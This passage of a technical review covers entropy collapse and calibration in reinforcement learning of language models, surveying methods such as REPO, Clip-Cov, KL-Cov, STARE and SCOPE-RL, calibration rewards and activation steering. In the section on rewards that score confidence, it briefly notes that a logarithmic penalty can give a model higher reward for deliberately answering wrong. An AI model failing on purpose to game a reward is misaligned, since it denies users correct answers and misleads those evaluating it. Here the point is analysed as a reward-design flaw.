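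A lower match rate could also have a harmless cause. The agents' reasoning became shorter over training, and a model that stops restating a problem before solving it leaves fewer clues about the prompt, even if its reasoning is just as specific.

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts whose answers all get similar scores. These prompts contribute little to learning the task, but other parts of the training objective, such as a bonus for entropy, apply to them as strongly as to any other prompt. To test this explanation, they ranked prompts by how much the scores of their answers varied, split them into four groups and trained a separate model on each. Performance and mutual information were highest for the group with the most varied scores and fell steadily across the other three.

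Their remedy is to train only on the prompts with the most varied scores. For Qwen2.5-3B trained with PPO, this raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%, mostly because of a gain on the box-pushing puzzle. The benefit disappeared in a navigation task when the researchers made the outcomes of moves very random, presumably because scores then varied mainly by luck.

### Entropy bonuses

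The most direct way to protect exploration is to add entropy to the training objective:

objective = expected reward + λ × entropy

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the bonus. It follows from the formula for how logits change entropy that the bonus changes each token's logit in proportion to p(v) × [S(v) − H], the token's probability times its excess surprise. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the bonus lowers A's logit by 0.31λ times the step size and raises B's and C's by 0.16λ and 0.15λ times the step size. These changes don't depend on which token is correct, so the bonus encourages both useful alternatives and mistakes.

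Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, tested three strengths of the bonus, set by λ, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 51.6 with plain GRPO, 51.7 with λ at 0.01, 51.1 at 0.03 and 47.2 at 0.05. The weakest bonus made almost no difference, and the strongest lowered the score by 4.4 points.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* identifies two drawbacks of the standard bonus. A fixed λ cannot adapt as entropy changes during training, and calculating entropy exactly takes a lot of memory because it requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary. The paper proposes a method called REPO, which changes the advantage instead:

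new advantage = A + β(S − H)

Positive excess surprise raises a token's advantage, and negative excess surprise lowers it. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.75 in a correct answer becomes 0.90 for token C and 0.71 for token A. In a wrong answer, an advantage of −0.25 becomes −0.10 for C and −0.29 for A. Rare tokens thus get more credit in correct answers and less blame in wrong ones.

The version used in the experiments also scales the adjustment by the size of the original advantage. A controller doubles the adjustment's strength whenever entropy is below its initial level and halves it whenever entropy is above that level. If the strength becomes very small, the controller can reverse the adjustment's sign to push entropy down. REPO outperformed GRPO on mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps.

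### Clip-Higher

DAPO uses Clip-Higher, which raises only the upper clipping limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2% before it stops contributing to updates on that batch. Measurements in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* support the explanation that the usual limit blocks rewards for unlikely tokens. Updates clipped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those clipped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

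If developers make only one update per batch, clipping never applies, so Clip-Higher has no effect, but entropy can still collapse. In the same paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero with either one or eight updates per batch, mostly within the first 50 steps.

The paper's own method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token's update would change entropy. Without relying on clipping, it then strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the two groups balance. If the increases add up to 1 unit and the decreases to 3, OPEFO multiplies the increases by 1.5 and the decreases by 0.5, so that both total 1.5.

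Rounding can cancel the effect of Clip-Higher. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves that rounding log probabilities to BF16 makes the measured probability ratio too high on average, so tokens reach the upper limit early. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, entropy collapsed despite the looser limit. Entropy rose instead after they stopped rounding the log probabilities and switched to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. Some earlier reports of entropy collapse may therefore be due to rounding as much as to the training method.

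The gains from Clip-Higher also depend on its setting. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, DAPO scored 51.9, barely above GRPO's 51.6. Raising the upper limit to 1.4 lowered the score to 47.3, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the score to 46.7.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues, who developed the covariance account, proposed two methods that target the few tokens contributing most to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov randomly selects a small number of tokens with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance but penalises the model for moving their probabilities away from those it had when it wrote the rollouts. The documentation of the training library verl, in verl's *Recipe* (2025), gives the results on seven mathematics benchmarks:

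| Method | Qwen2.5-7B average | Qwen2.5-32B average | 32B on AIME 2024 | 32B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov improved the larger model's average by 6.4 points and the smaller one's by 2.0. (The published averages are not simple means of the seven scores, but the simple means for the larger model also differ by 6.4.) Most of the gain came from difficult competition problems. On the easier MATH-500, KL-Cov scored about the same as GRPO. We would expect this pattern if exploration matters most where the model's usual approach fails. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher.

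Other researchers have found smaller gains. Wang, Li and colleagues tested KL-Cov on three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and it beat GRPO by only 0.6 to 0.8 points. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, KL-Cov had the highest average score of the six methods on the 7-billion-parameter model but scored below GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter one.

Clip-Cov also failed badly in one of those experiments. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format. By then nearly every rollout failed, so most groups had no differences in score. Without those differences, Clip-Cov seldom found any tokens to act on, and preserving entropy could not restore the learning signal.

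### STARE

Luo and colleagues' method, STARE, uses surprise directly to decide which tokens get more weight. It ranks all tokens from answers with positive advantages by surprise. If policy entropy is below a target of 0.3 nats, it multiplies the updates for the most surprising 10% by 1.1. Once entropy reaches the target, training reverts to ordinary GRPO. STARE computes surprise from the model's output probabilities, so it needs no access to hidden states.

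The method ranks tokens by surprise instead of excess surprise because finding the exact boundary between tokens that raise entropy and tokens that lower it would require the full distribution at every position. Ranking by surprise alone can misclassify tokens, as can the batch averages in Cui and colleagues' covariance formula. To check how often this happens, the researchers calculated the exact boundary for the selected tokens. About 60% were on the entropy-raising side early in training, rising to about 95% later. On Qwen2.5-32B, the selected tokens included many words that signal a change of direction or a check, such as "but", "instead" and "verification".

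A small change in the weight could turn falling entropy into rising entropy. Without the target, a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the decline, 1.05 made entropy grow steadily, and 2 made it diverge. Entropy that settled too high also hurt training. With the target, multipliers from 1.05 to 1.5 all kept entropy close to 0.3 nats, so the exact weight matters much less when the controller is used.

| Model | GRPO baseline, average of six benchmarks | STARE |
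|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1 | 60.7 |

The longest comparison ran for 5,000 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under the baseline, entropy approached zero by step 1,000, and accuracy on the AIME competition problems stopped improving at about the same time. With STARE, accuracy kept rising until the end. Its pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, was also higher throughout.

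Rewarding rare tokens in correct answers may not be essential. The researchers also tried rewarding common tokens less, penalising common tokens more, and penalising rare tokens less. Each of these held off the collapse and scored between 39.6% and 42.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.1% for the baseline and 44.2% for the original method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping entropy up, whichever method is used.

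### Sampling temperature

Wang, Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature to get more varied rollouts did not prevent collapse under ordinary GRPO. They then kept the normal rollouts and added 64 answers per update, either all correct or all incorrect, sampled at a different temperature. When the added answers were sampled at high temperature, learning from correct ones raised entropy, and learning from incorrect ones lowered it faster than GRPO alone. At low temperature, both effects reversed.

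The three-token example shows why. Rewarding a sample of A lowers entropy and rewarding B or C raises it, and at a temperature of 1 these effects cancel out on average. A higher temperature makes samples of B and C more common, so increases outweigh decreases. A negative advantage reverses every sign (η is again the step size):

| Sampling temperature | Average entropy change, correct answers | Average entropy change, incorrect answers |
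|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.03η | +0.03η |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | +0.03η | −0.03η |

The table assumes that correctness doesn't depend on which token the model samples. Under GRPO, positive and negative advantages balance within a group, so changing the temperature for all rollouts has no consistent effect in this simple case.

SCOPE-RL, the method based on this finding, adds correct answers to GRPO and adjusts the sampling temperature to steer entropy H towards a target H₀. The added answers make up less than 2% of the total. The temperature is set to 1 + H₀ − H, kept between 0.8 and 1.2, so it rises as entropy falls.

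Developers normally reweight such answers to correct for sampling them from a different distribution. When the researchers did this, entropy declined again. This is what we would expect from the example, because reweighting restores the balance between A, B and C that exists at a temperature of 1.

SCOPE-RL raised the average benchmark score by 2.0 to 3.2 points over GRPO on three models. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B with up to 1,024 attempts per problem:

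| Training | pass@1024, AIME 2024 | pass@1024, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| SCOPE-RL | 86.7% | 76.7% |

GRPO reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all, and SCOPE-RL avoided that loss. There is less evidence that SCOPE-RL expanded what the model could do, because its advantage over the untrained model was only two problems out of 30 in one year's competition and one out of 30 in the other's.

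### When entropy rises too far

Methods that prevent collapse can cause the opposite problem, entropy explosion. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO. Clip-Higher prevented collapse, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy levelled off. The tokens with the highest entropy also became less varied. Early on they included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly formulaic connecting words such as "so" and "let". High entropy therefore did not mean that the model was still trying new approaches.

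Entropy grew fastest in answers with negative advantages. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that training only on negative advantages more than doubled entropy. Wang, Li and colleagues found a more extreme increase when the extra answers in SCOPE-RL were all incorrect. Entropy reached 7.2 nats by step 250, equivalent to choosing among more than 1,300 equally likely options for every token.

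Wu and colleagues propose changing the baseline from which GRPO calculates advantages. In one setting, if the model solves a problem no more than 60% of the time, the baseline is 0, so correct answers get a positive advantage and wrong ones are ignored. If it solves the problem more often, the baseline is 1, so only wrong answers count. Before GRPO's usual rescaling, the advantages for a group of eight would be:

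| Correct answers in the group | GRPO: correct / wrong | New baseline: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1 / 0 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0 / −1 |

On hard problems, this removes the many small penalties that the researchers blame for entropy explosion. On easy ones, it stops rewarding answers the model already gives most of the time, because rewarding them would lower entropy. About 80% of answers end up with an advantage of zero. The change stabilised entropy and improved pass@1, but pass@16 stayed about the same, so it seems to have made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve.

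### How much entropy is best?

SCOPE-RL's adjustable target allows a fairly direct test of different entropy levels. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score was 53.0 with a target of 0.25 nats, 54.8 at 0.5, 53.5 at 0.75 and 53.1 at 1.0. All four beat GRPO, whose entropy collapsed. An intermediate target did best on average, but the differences were small, and the lowest target did best on AIME 2024. The right target may also vary between models.

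Lower entropy can also help. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which researchers trained models only to minimise entropy, with no correct answers to learn from. This can improve pass@1 if the model's most probable answers are already usually right, although it tends to harm pass@k.

*Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* (ICML 2026) attributes the conflicting results to how much a model's correct and incorrect answers differ in distribution. The paper's method switches between raising and lowering entropy as this difference changes during training. The method improved pass@k by 6.7% on AIME 2024 and by 17.5% on puzzles compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes sense that the best direction could change, because lowering entropy mostly removes errors when correct answers are concentrated and errors are scattered, but removes the solutions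 that training needs to find when those are rare alternatives to a confident mistake.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* found that accuracy depended more on a model's entropy throughout training than on its final entropy. If two runs had similar entropy until the last few steps, a late drop in one made little difference to its accuracy. The paper's best AppWorld result, 79% on the normal test set, came from RLOO, a method with no entropy controller that made one update per batch at the higher FP16 precision.

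A late drop in entropy can still do harm if the model is then trained on a different task. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B models on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. In both orders, models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did poorly on the second task, while those trained with REPO still had enough variety in their answers to learn it.

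## What falling entropy does to calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Falling entropy makes a language model's probabilities more extreme, so a calibrated model becomes overconfident unless it also becomes right more often. Researchers study at least three kinds of calibration, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

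### Three kinds of calibration

A model's next-token predictions are calibrated when, for example, about 70% of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be the next token. Pretraining encourages calibration because it penalises false confidence.

Answer calibration concerns whether a whole answer is right. A model can word the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so no single token's probability gives its confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 answers at temperature 1 and groups them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or calculate confidence from token probabilities.

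The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Cao and colleagues call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own generations equals its log loss on human text, which is its average surprise on that text. A model is underconfident in this sense if its entropy is higher than its log loss, and overconfident if its entropy is lower. The definition doesn't involve correctness.

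### Losing entropy without gaining accuracy

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with two possible answers. Before training, a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on easy questions, where that answer is right 90% of the time, and 0.6 on hard ones, where it is right 60% of the time. Training then raises the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.9 without changing which answers the model prefers.

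| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per answer (nats) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy of the preferred answer | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of sampled answers | 67% | 74% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.195 |
| Average surprise of the correct answer (nats) | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The new ECE is the average of 0.09 and 0.30, or 0.195. If we treat the correct answers as the reference text, the model has also lost entropy calibration, since its entropy is now far below its average surprise on that text.

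Sampled answers became more accurate because the model samples its most probable answer more often, although it learned nothing about which answers are correct. A reward for correct answers therefore reinforces this change until the model always gives its most probable answer. Sampled accuracy would then be 75% and the ECE 0.25.

The same fall in entropy could leave calibration unharmed. If the preferred answers had become right 99% and 90% of the time, the ECE would still be zero. If a model only stops varying its wording, its policy entropy falls while its confidence in each answer stays the same.

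### Evidence from trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions.

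They explain this by saying that pretraining pushes a model to correct its miscalibration, while DPO and rewards for correctness provide no comparable pressure. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of its preferred answer on all such questions would reduce its loss, so pretraining should already have made that correction. The model can make the correction only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

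Base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right but was often only slightly more common than the others. For such a model, a moderate loss of entropy could improve calibration before further loss harmed it.

Jin and colleagues studied the link with entropy collapse directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and setting the coefficient of the objective's entropy term to −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A negative coefficient rewards lower entropy. They compared the average log probability per token in correct and incorrect answers.

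GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the lead that correct answers had before training. Of the four runs, the one with the negative coefficient showed the largest changes and lost the most entropy, while the one at 0.002 showed the smallest changes and lost the least. Jin and colleagues conclude that more severe collapse goes with worse miscalibration, though they call the link only a "potential correlation".

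The experiment changes the coefficient directly, so it is good evidence that the entropy term affects these probabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about calibration. For text sampled at a temperature of 1, the average log probability is the negative of the entropy, so reporting higher log probabilities is almost the same as reporting the entropy collapse.

The narrower gap could also follow from the fall in entropy. Suppose average surprise drops from 0.3 to 0.015 nats in correct answers and from 0.6 to 0.03 in incorrect ones. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.015 nats, but incorrect answers are still twice as surprising, so the model may separate them from correct ones just as well as before. To test for miscalibration, researchers would need to compare each run's confidence with its accuracy.

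In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024. With training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. If the model was overconfident in every bin, accuracy rose about half as much as confidence.

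It is unclear what this confidence measures. The paper defines token-based confidence as the product of the token probabilities in an answer, but a 500-token answer would then need an average probability of about 0.9997 per token to reach 0.88. The reported figure seems more likely to be an average over tokens. In that case, the rise corresponds to a drop in surprise from about 0.13 to 0.02 nats per token, and there is no reason to expect such an average to match the share of correct answers.

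Ma and colleagues also argue that rewards for correctness inherently lead to overconfidence. They state that without an entropy term, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer. Their proof shows only that such a policy is optimal. Splitting the probability between two correct answers earns the same reward, so a policy can maximize the reward without collapsing onto one answer.

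### Overconfidence from GRPO's scaling

The way GRPO scales advantages can also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of partly random events, such as whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

| Training method | ECE, simulated data | ECE, gene experiments with Qwen3-4B |
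|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods were about equally accurate at predicting whether an event would happen. The difference in calibration came from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, and clipping had no noticeable effect on it.

Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half the forecasts say 75% and half say 85%. When the event happens, the higher forecast scores 0.125 more than the lower one. When it doesn't, the higher forecast scores 0.511 less. These differences nearly cancel on average (0.8 × 0.125 against 0.2 × 0.511) because both forecasts are equally far from the true rate.

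Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size. The higher forecast then has an advantage of +1 in 80% of groups and −1 in the other 20%, or +0.6 on average, so training pushes the forecasts upward. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a model to forecast events, omits the division for this reason. According to the paper, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes when there are more than two possible outcomes.

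Jin and colleagues describe their result as consistent with this study, but it isn't evidence that lost entropy causes miscalibration. For events that happen 80% of the time, a model that always outputs "80%" is perfectly calibrated and one that always outputs "99%" is badly overconfident, though both have zero entropy.

### Entropy compared with human text

Falling entropy can improve entropy calibration, because base models start with too much entropy. Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy was well above their log loss on human text, and that this calibration error was only slightly smaller in larger models. In their fits, the error scales as model size to a power that averaged about −0.05 for encyclopedia articles and stories and −0.3 for computer programs. A model ten times larger would have an error about 11% smaller on articles and stories and about 50% smaller on programs.

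They attribute the slow improvement to the rare tokens that disrupt generated text. If the frequency of the token ranked k is proportional to 1/k^α, the chance of generating a token that appeared only once among m training examples is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

Measured α was close to 1 for text, where more data barely helps because new rare words keep appearing. For code, α was about 1.5, which predicts a power of −0.33, close to the measured power.

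Developers usually reduce excess entropy by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, and each reduction lowered entropy but raised the log loss on human text. In the earlier three-token example, where human text follows the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 lowers entropy from 0.80 to 0.35 nats and raises log loss from 0.80 to 0.99. Excluding token C makes the log loss infinite, because human writers sometimes use it.

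Instruction tuning has a similar drawback, and it left the largest models with entropy below their log loss. A model may therefore already be overconfident in this sense when reinforcement learning begins, and losing more entropy would widen the gap.

Cao and colleagues prove that the cost is avoidable in principle. Their procedure makes a token less likely if the text after it would have high entropy:

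new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α) × exp(−α × F)

Here α is a strength fitted at each position (not the exponent above), and F is the expected total entropy of the rest of the text. If two tokens start out equally likely and have F of 100 and 200 nats, an α of 0.01 would make the first about 2.7 times as likely as the second. Lowering the temperature would leave them equally likely, even if only the second tends to derail the text.

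If researchers can train predictors of F with a small average error δ, the theorem shows that the adjusted model's log loss is no higher than the original's and that its calibration error per token is at most about 2δ, plus a term for imperfect fitting. But the procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. For 1,024 positions and Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is about 131 million predictors, so the adjustment is possible in principle but not practical.

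### Rewards that score confidence

A more practical approach is to reward good calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model state its confidence q after each answer. In their method, RLCR, the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

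p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right, where the score is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. If p is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.36, while reporting certainty gives 0.20.

Some penalties for inaccurate forecasts, such as a logarithmic penalty, can give a model a higher reward for failing on purpose. If the model tries to answer correctly, has a 50% chance of being right, and states 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. If it deliberately answers wrong and states a confidence of zero, its reward is 0.

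Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and also tested it on six other datasets:

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

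Ordinary RLVR improved calibration on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points, but worsened it on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. Measuring calibration only on the training task could therefore miss the worse calibration on other datasets.

The probabilities of the answer tokens were also poorly calibrated. After ordinary RLVR, their average had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, because the model usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then gave the answer's tokens probabilities near 1. These inflated averages still ranked answers fairly well. A correct answer had a higher average than an incorrect one 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the confidence that RLCR models stated.

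In Ma and colleagues' experiments, RLCR improved calibration but lowered accuracy. They prove that, if more confident answers are more often correct, the update that most improves an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves its calibration. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible policy, not the path training takes towards it.

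Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by training the reasoning tokens only on correctness and the confidence tokens only on calibration. The target for the confidence tokens also uses the share of correct answers in the group, which varies less than the result of a single answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method matched GRPO's accuracy and lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

Calibration rewards don't necessarily preserve entropy, so a well-calibrated model may still explore little. Under RLCR, a model can earn the highest expected reward by always giving the same answer with the same stated confidence, provided that confidence matches the answer's probability of being correct.

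### Surprise and correctness

A false statement can have low surprise. Suppose a model continues "The largest desert in the world is" with "the Sahara" at a probability of 0.4 and "Antarctica" at 0.05. The false answer, the Sahara, has a surprise of 0.9 nats and the true answer has 3.0, because people often write that the Sahara is the largest.

Errors can also make later errors unsurprising. If a model writes that 17 × 24 is 418 instead of 408 and then adds 10, the wrong total of 428 is the expected continuation of the preceding text. Low surprise at that point shows only that the total is consistent with the earlier mistake.

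Surprise still carries some information about correctness, since base models are fairly well calibrated, but other internal signals seem to track success more directly. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's hidden states that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. Positions along this direction distinguished correct code from corrupted code, and high stated confidence from low. Steering the model towards the end that represents likely success suppressed self-correction, so making a model internally more confident could also stop it from fixing its mistakes.

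Researchers can also estimate correctness from hidden states without changing them. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes MICE, a method for models that use software tools. It decodes a provisional output from each layer, measures how similar each one is to the final output, and trains a classifier on these similarities to predict whether the final output is correct. Unlike the surprise signal, the classifier learns from examples labeled as correct or incorrect.

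### Could steering the surprise signal help?

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the effect of steering along the surprise centroids on entropy, but not on accuracy or calibration. If steering mainly rescales the logits, it would work like a change in temperature. In the example with easy and hard questions, a temperature of 2 would lower the trained model's probabilities from 0.99 and 0.90 to 0.91 and 0.75, and its ECE from 0.195 to 0.08.

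Rescaling improves calibration, but no single temperature gets the ECE below about 0.07, because training inflated confidence more on hard questions than on easy ones. Rescaling also does not help identify which of the model's preferred answers are wrong. Sampling answers at the higher temperature lowers accuracy from 74% to 69%. Lowering the surprise signal would make this model even more overconfident, though it might help an underconfident one.

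Steering could do more than rescale confidence if it changed confidence by different amounts on different questions. Researchers could test this by steering a model on questions with known answers and comparing it with an unsteered model whose temperature is set to give the same average entropy. If the steered model had a lower calibration error at equal accuracy, or separated right answers from wrong ones better, steering would be doing something temperature cannot. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* does not answer this question for its entropy direction, because the choices in that experiment had no correct answers.

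Steering can improve the calibration of stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that steering against an overconfidence direction substantially reduced expected calibration error in six combinations of model and dataset. In most of them, calibration was best at a moderate steering strength and levelled off or got worse at higher strengths.

Two other papers, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), steer models along confidence directions and measure how often they decline to answer. A change in that rate shows that the direction affects behaviour, but calibration depends on whether the model declines the questions it would have got wrong.

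Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, address this by adjusting stated confidence separately for each question. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a direction that predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80, and that was nearly at right angles to the direction for stated confidence. Steering along the confidence direction by a fixed amount shifted confidence on every question. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering one way lowered average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18%, and steering the other way raised it to 86%.

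The full method first estimates the model's accuracy on a question from its hidden states, then steers its stated confidence to match. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Surprise steering might be able to replace the second step if the aim were to adjust output probabilities instead of stated percentages, but it would still need a separate estimate of correctness to set how far to steer on each question.

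## Steering internal signals during training

Most methods for preventing entropy collapse change the training objective, the advantages, the clipping rule or the sampling temperature. Steering changes the hidden states that produce the model's predictions, so it might lead the model to try a different approach, whereas a higher temperature would only make it choose less likely words more often. No one appears to have published an experiment that steers the surprise signal during reinforcement learning. Asvin G. and Lindsey steered it only in models with fixed weights. Other researchers have steered different directions during training, and their results suggest how steering the surprise signal might work or go wrong.

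### Entropic activation steering

The nearest precedent is entropic activation steering (EAST). *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) introduced it to make models explore more when they make decisions. The paper tests it mainly on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, with a standard exploration problem called a two-armed bandit. The model repeatedly chose between two buttons, each of which gave a random score, and wrote a short thought before each choice. The goal was to maximise the total score.

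Mixtral usually settled on one button after a few presses, even when both buttons had the same average score (100) and standard deviation (10). Raising the sampling temperature barely changed this, even at temperatures so high that the model stopped producing valid choices. Late in one run, the wording of the thought had no effect on which button the model chose.

To build the steering vector, the researchers recorded the hidden state z at the last token of each prompt, just before the model responded. They sampled 25 responses to that prompt and calculated the entropy h of the chosen buttons. The vector is

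u = (1/Z) Σ h × (z − average z in the same run)

where Z is the sum of all the entropies. Suppose the hidden state were a single number, with values of 5, 3 and 1 at three points in a run, and that the entropies there were 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The average hidden state is 3, so the vector is (0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0 × −2)/0.9, or 1.33. A second run with the same entropies and hidden states of 15, 13 and 11 would give the same result. Subtracting each run's average removes what is particular to that run, and in preliminary experiments the method did not work without this step.

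While the model wrote its response, the researchers added a multiple of u to the hidden state of each new token at layer 16. This greatly increased the entropy of the model's choices, and it kept exploring for longer. Shuffling the vector's components, which preserves its length, removed the effect. Steering also made words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" more common in the model's thoughts, whereas typical words without steering included "reinforces" and "superior". A vector from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines. The method worked on a second model, DBRX, as well.

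The vector may represent more than uncertainty. Entropy fell quickly during each run, so the prompts with the highest entropy were mostly early ones, with few past results. Steering could therefore make the model act as if it had seen less evidence. More exploration is also not always better. If the buttons average 95 and 105 points, each extra press of the worse one earns 10 fewer points on average.

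EAST controls the entropy of a decision that the model reaches over many tokens, whereas surprise steering is known to change only the entropy of the next token. The temperature results show that next-token entropy can rise without an increase in the entropy of the decision. If surprise steering mainly rescales the logits, it may have the same limitation as temperature.

Later work has found other directions related to exploration. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studied whether models stay within a cluster of related ideas or switch to another. Steering at layer 26 of Gemma-9B raised its switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.07. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes a method that steers reasoning towards states associated with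 progress on a problem, to increase the chance of a correct solution. Both methods act on a model with fixed weights.

### Three ways to use the surprise signal

Developers could use the surprise signal during reinforcement learning in at least three ways:

| Use | Steering while sampling | Steering while updating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer only the rollouts | Yes | No | Rollouts come from a different policy |
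| Steer throughout training | Yes | Yes | The model may offset the vector or come to depend on it |
| Monitor the signal | No | No | It may add little to surprise calculated from the output |

### Steering only the rollouts

In the simplest version, the training program adds a vector pointing towards high surprise and samples a group of answers. After a checker scores them, the program removes the vector, recalculates each token's probability, and updates the weights. After training, developers use the model without steering.

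The difficulty is that one policy writes the answers and another learns from them. Let q be the steered model's probability for a token and p the unsteered model's, both before the update. The correction is the importance ratio

w = p(x)/q(x)

GRPO already uses r, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability before the update. This ratio is normally used for tokens sampled from p. Multiplying it by w also accounts for the steering.

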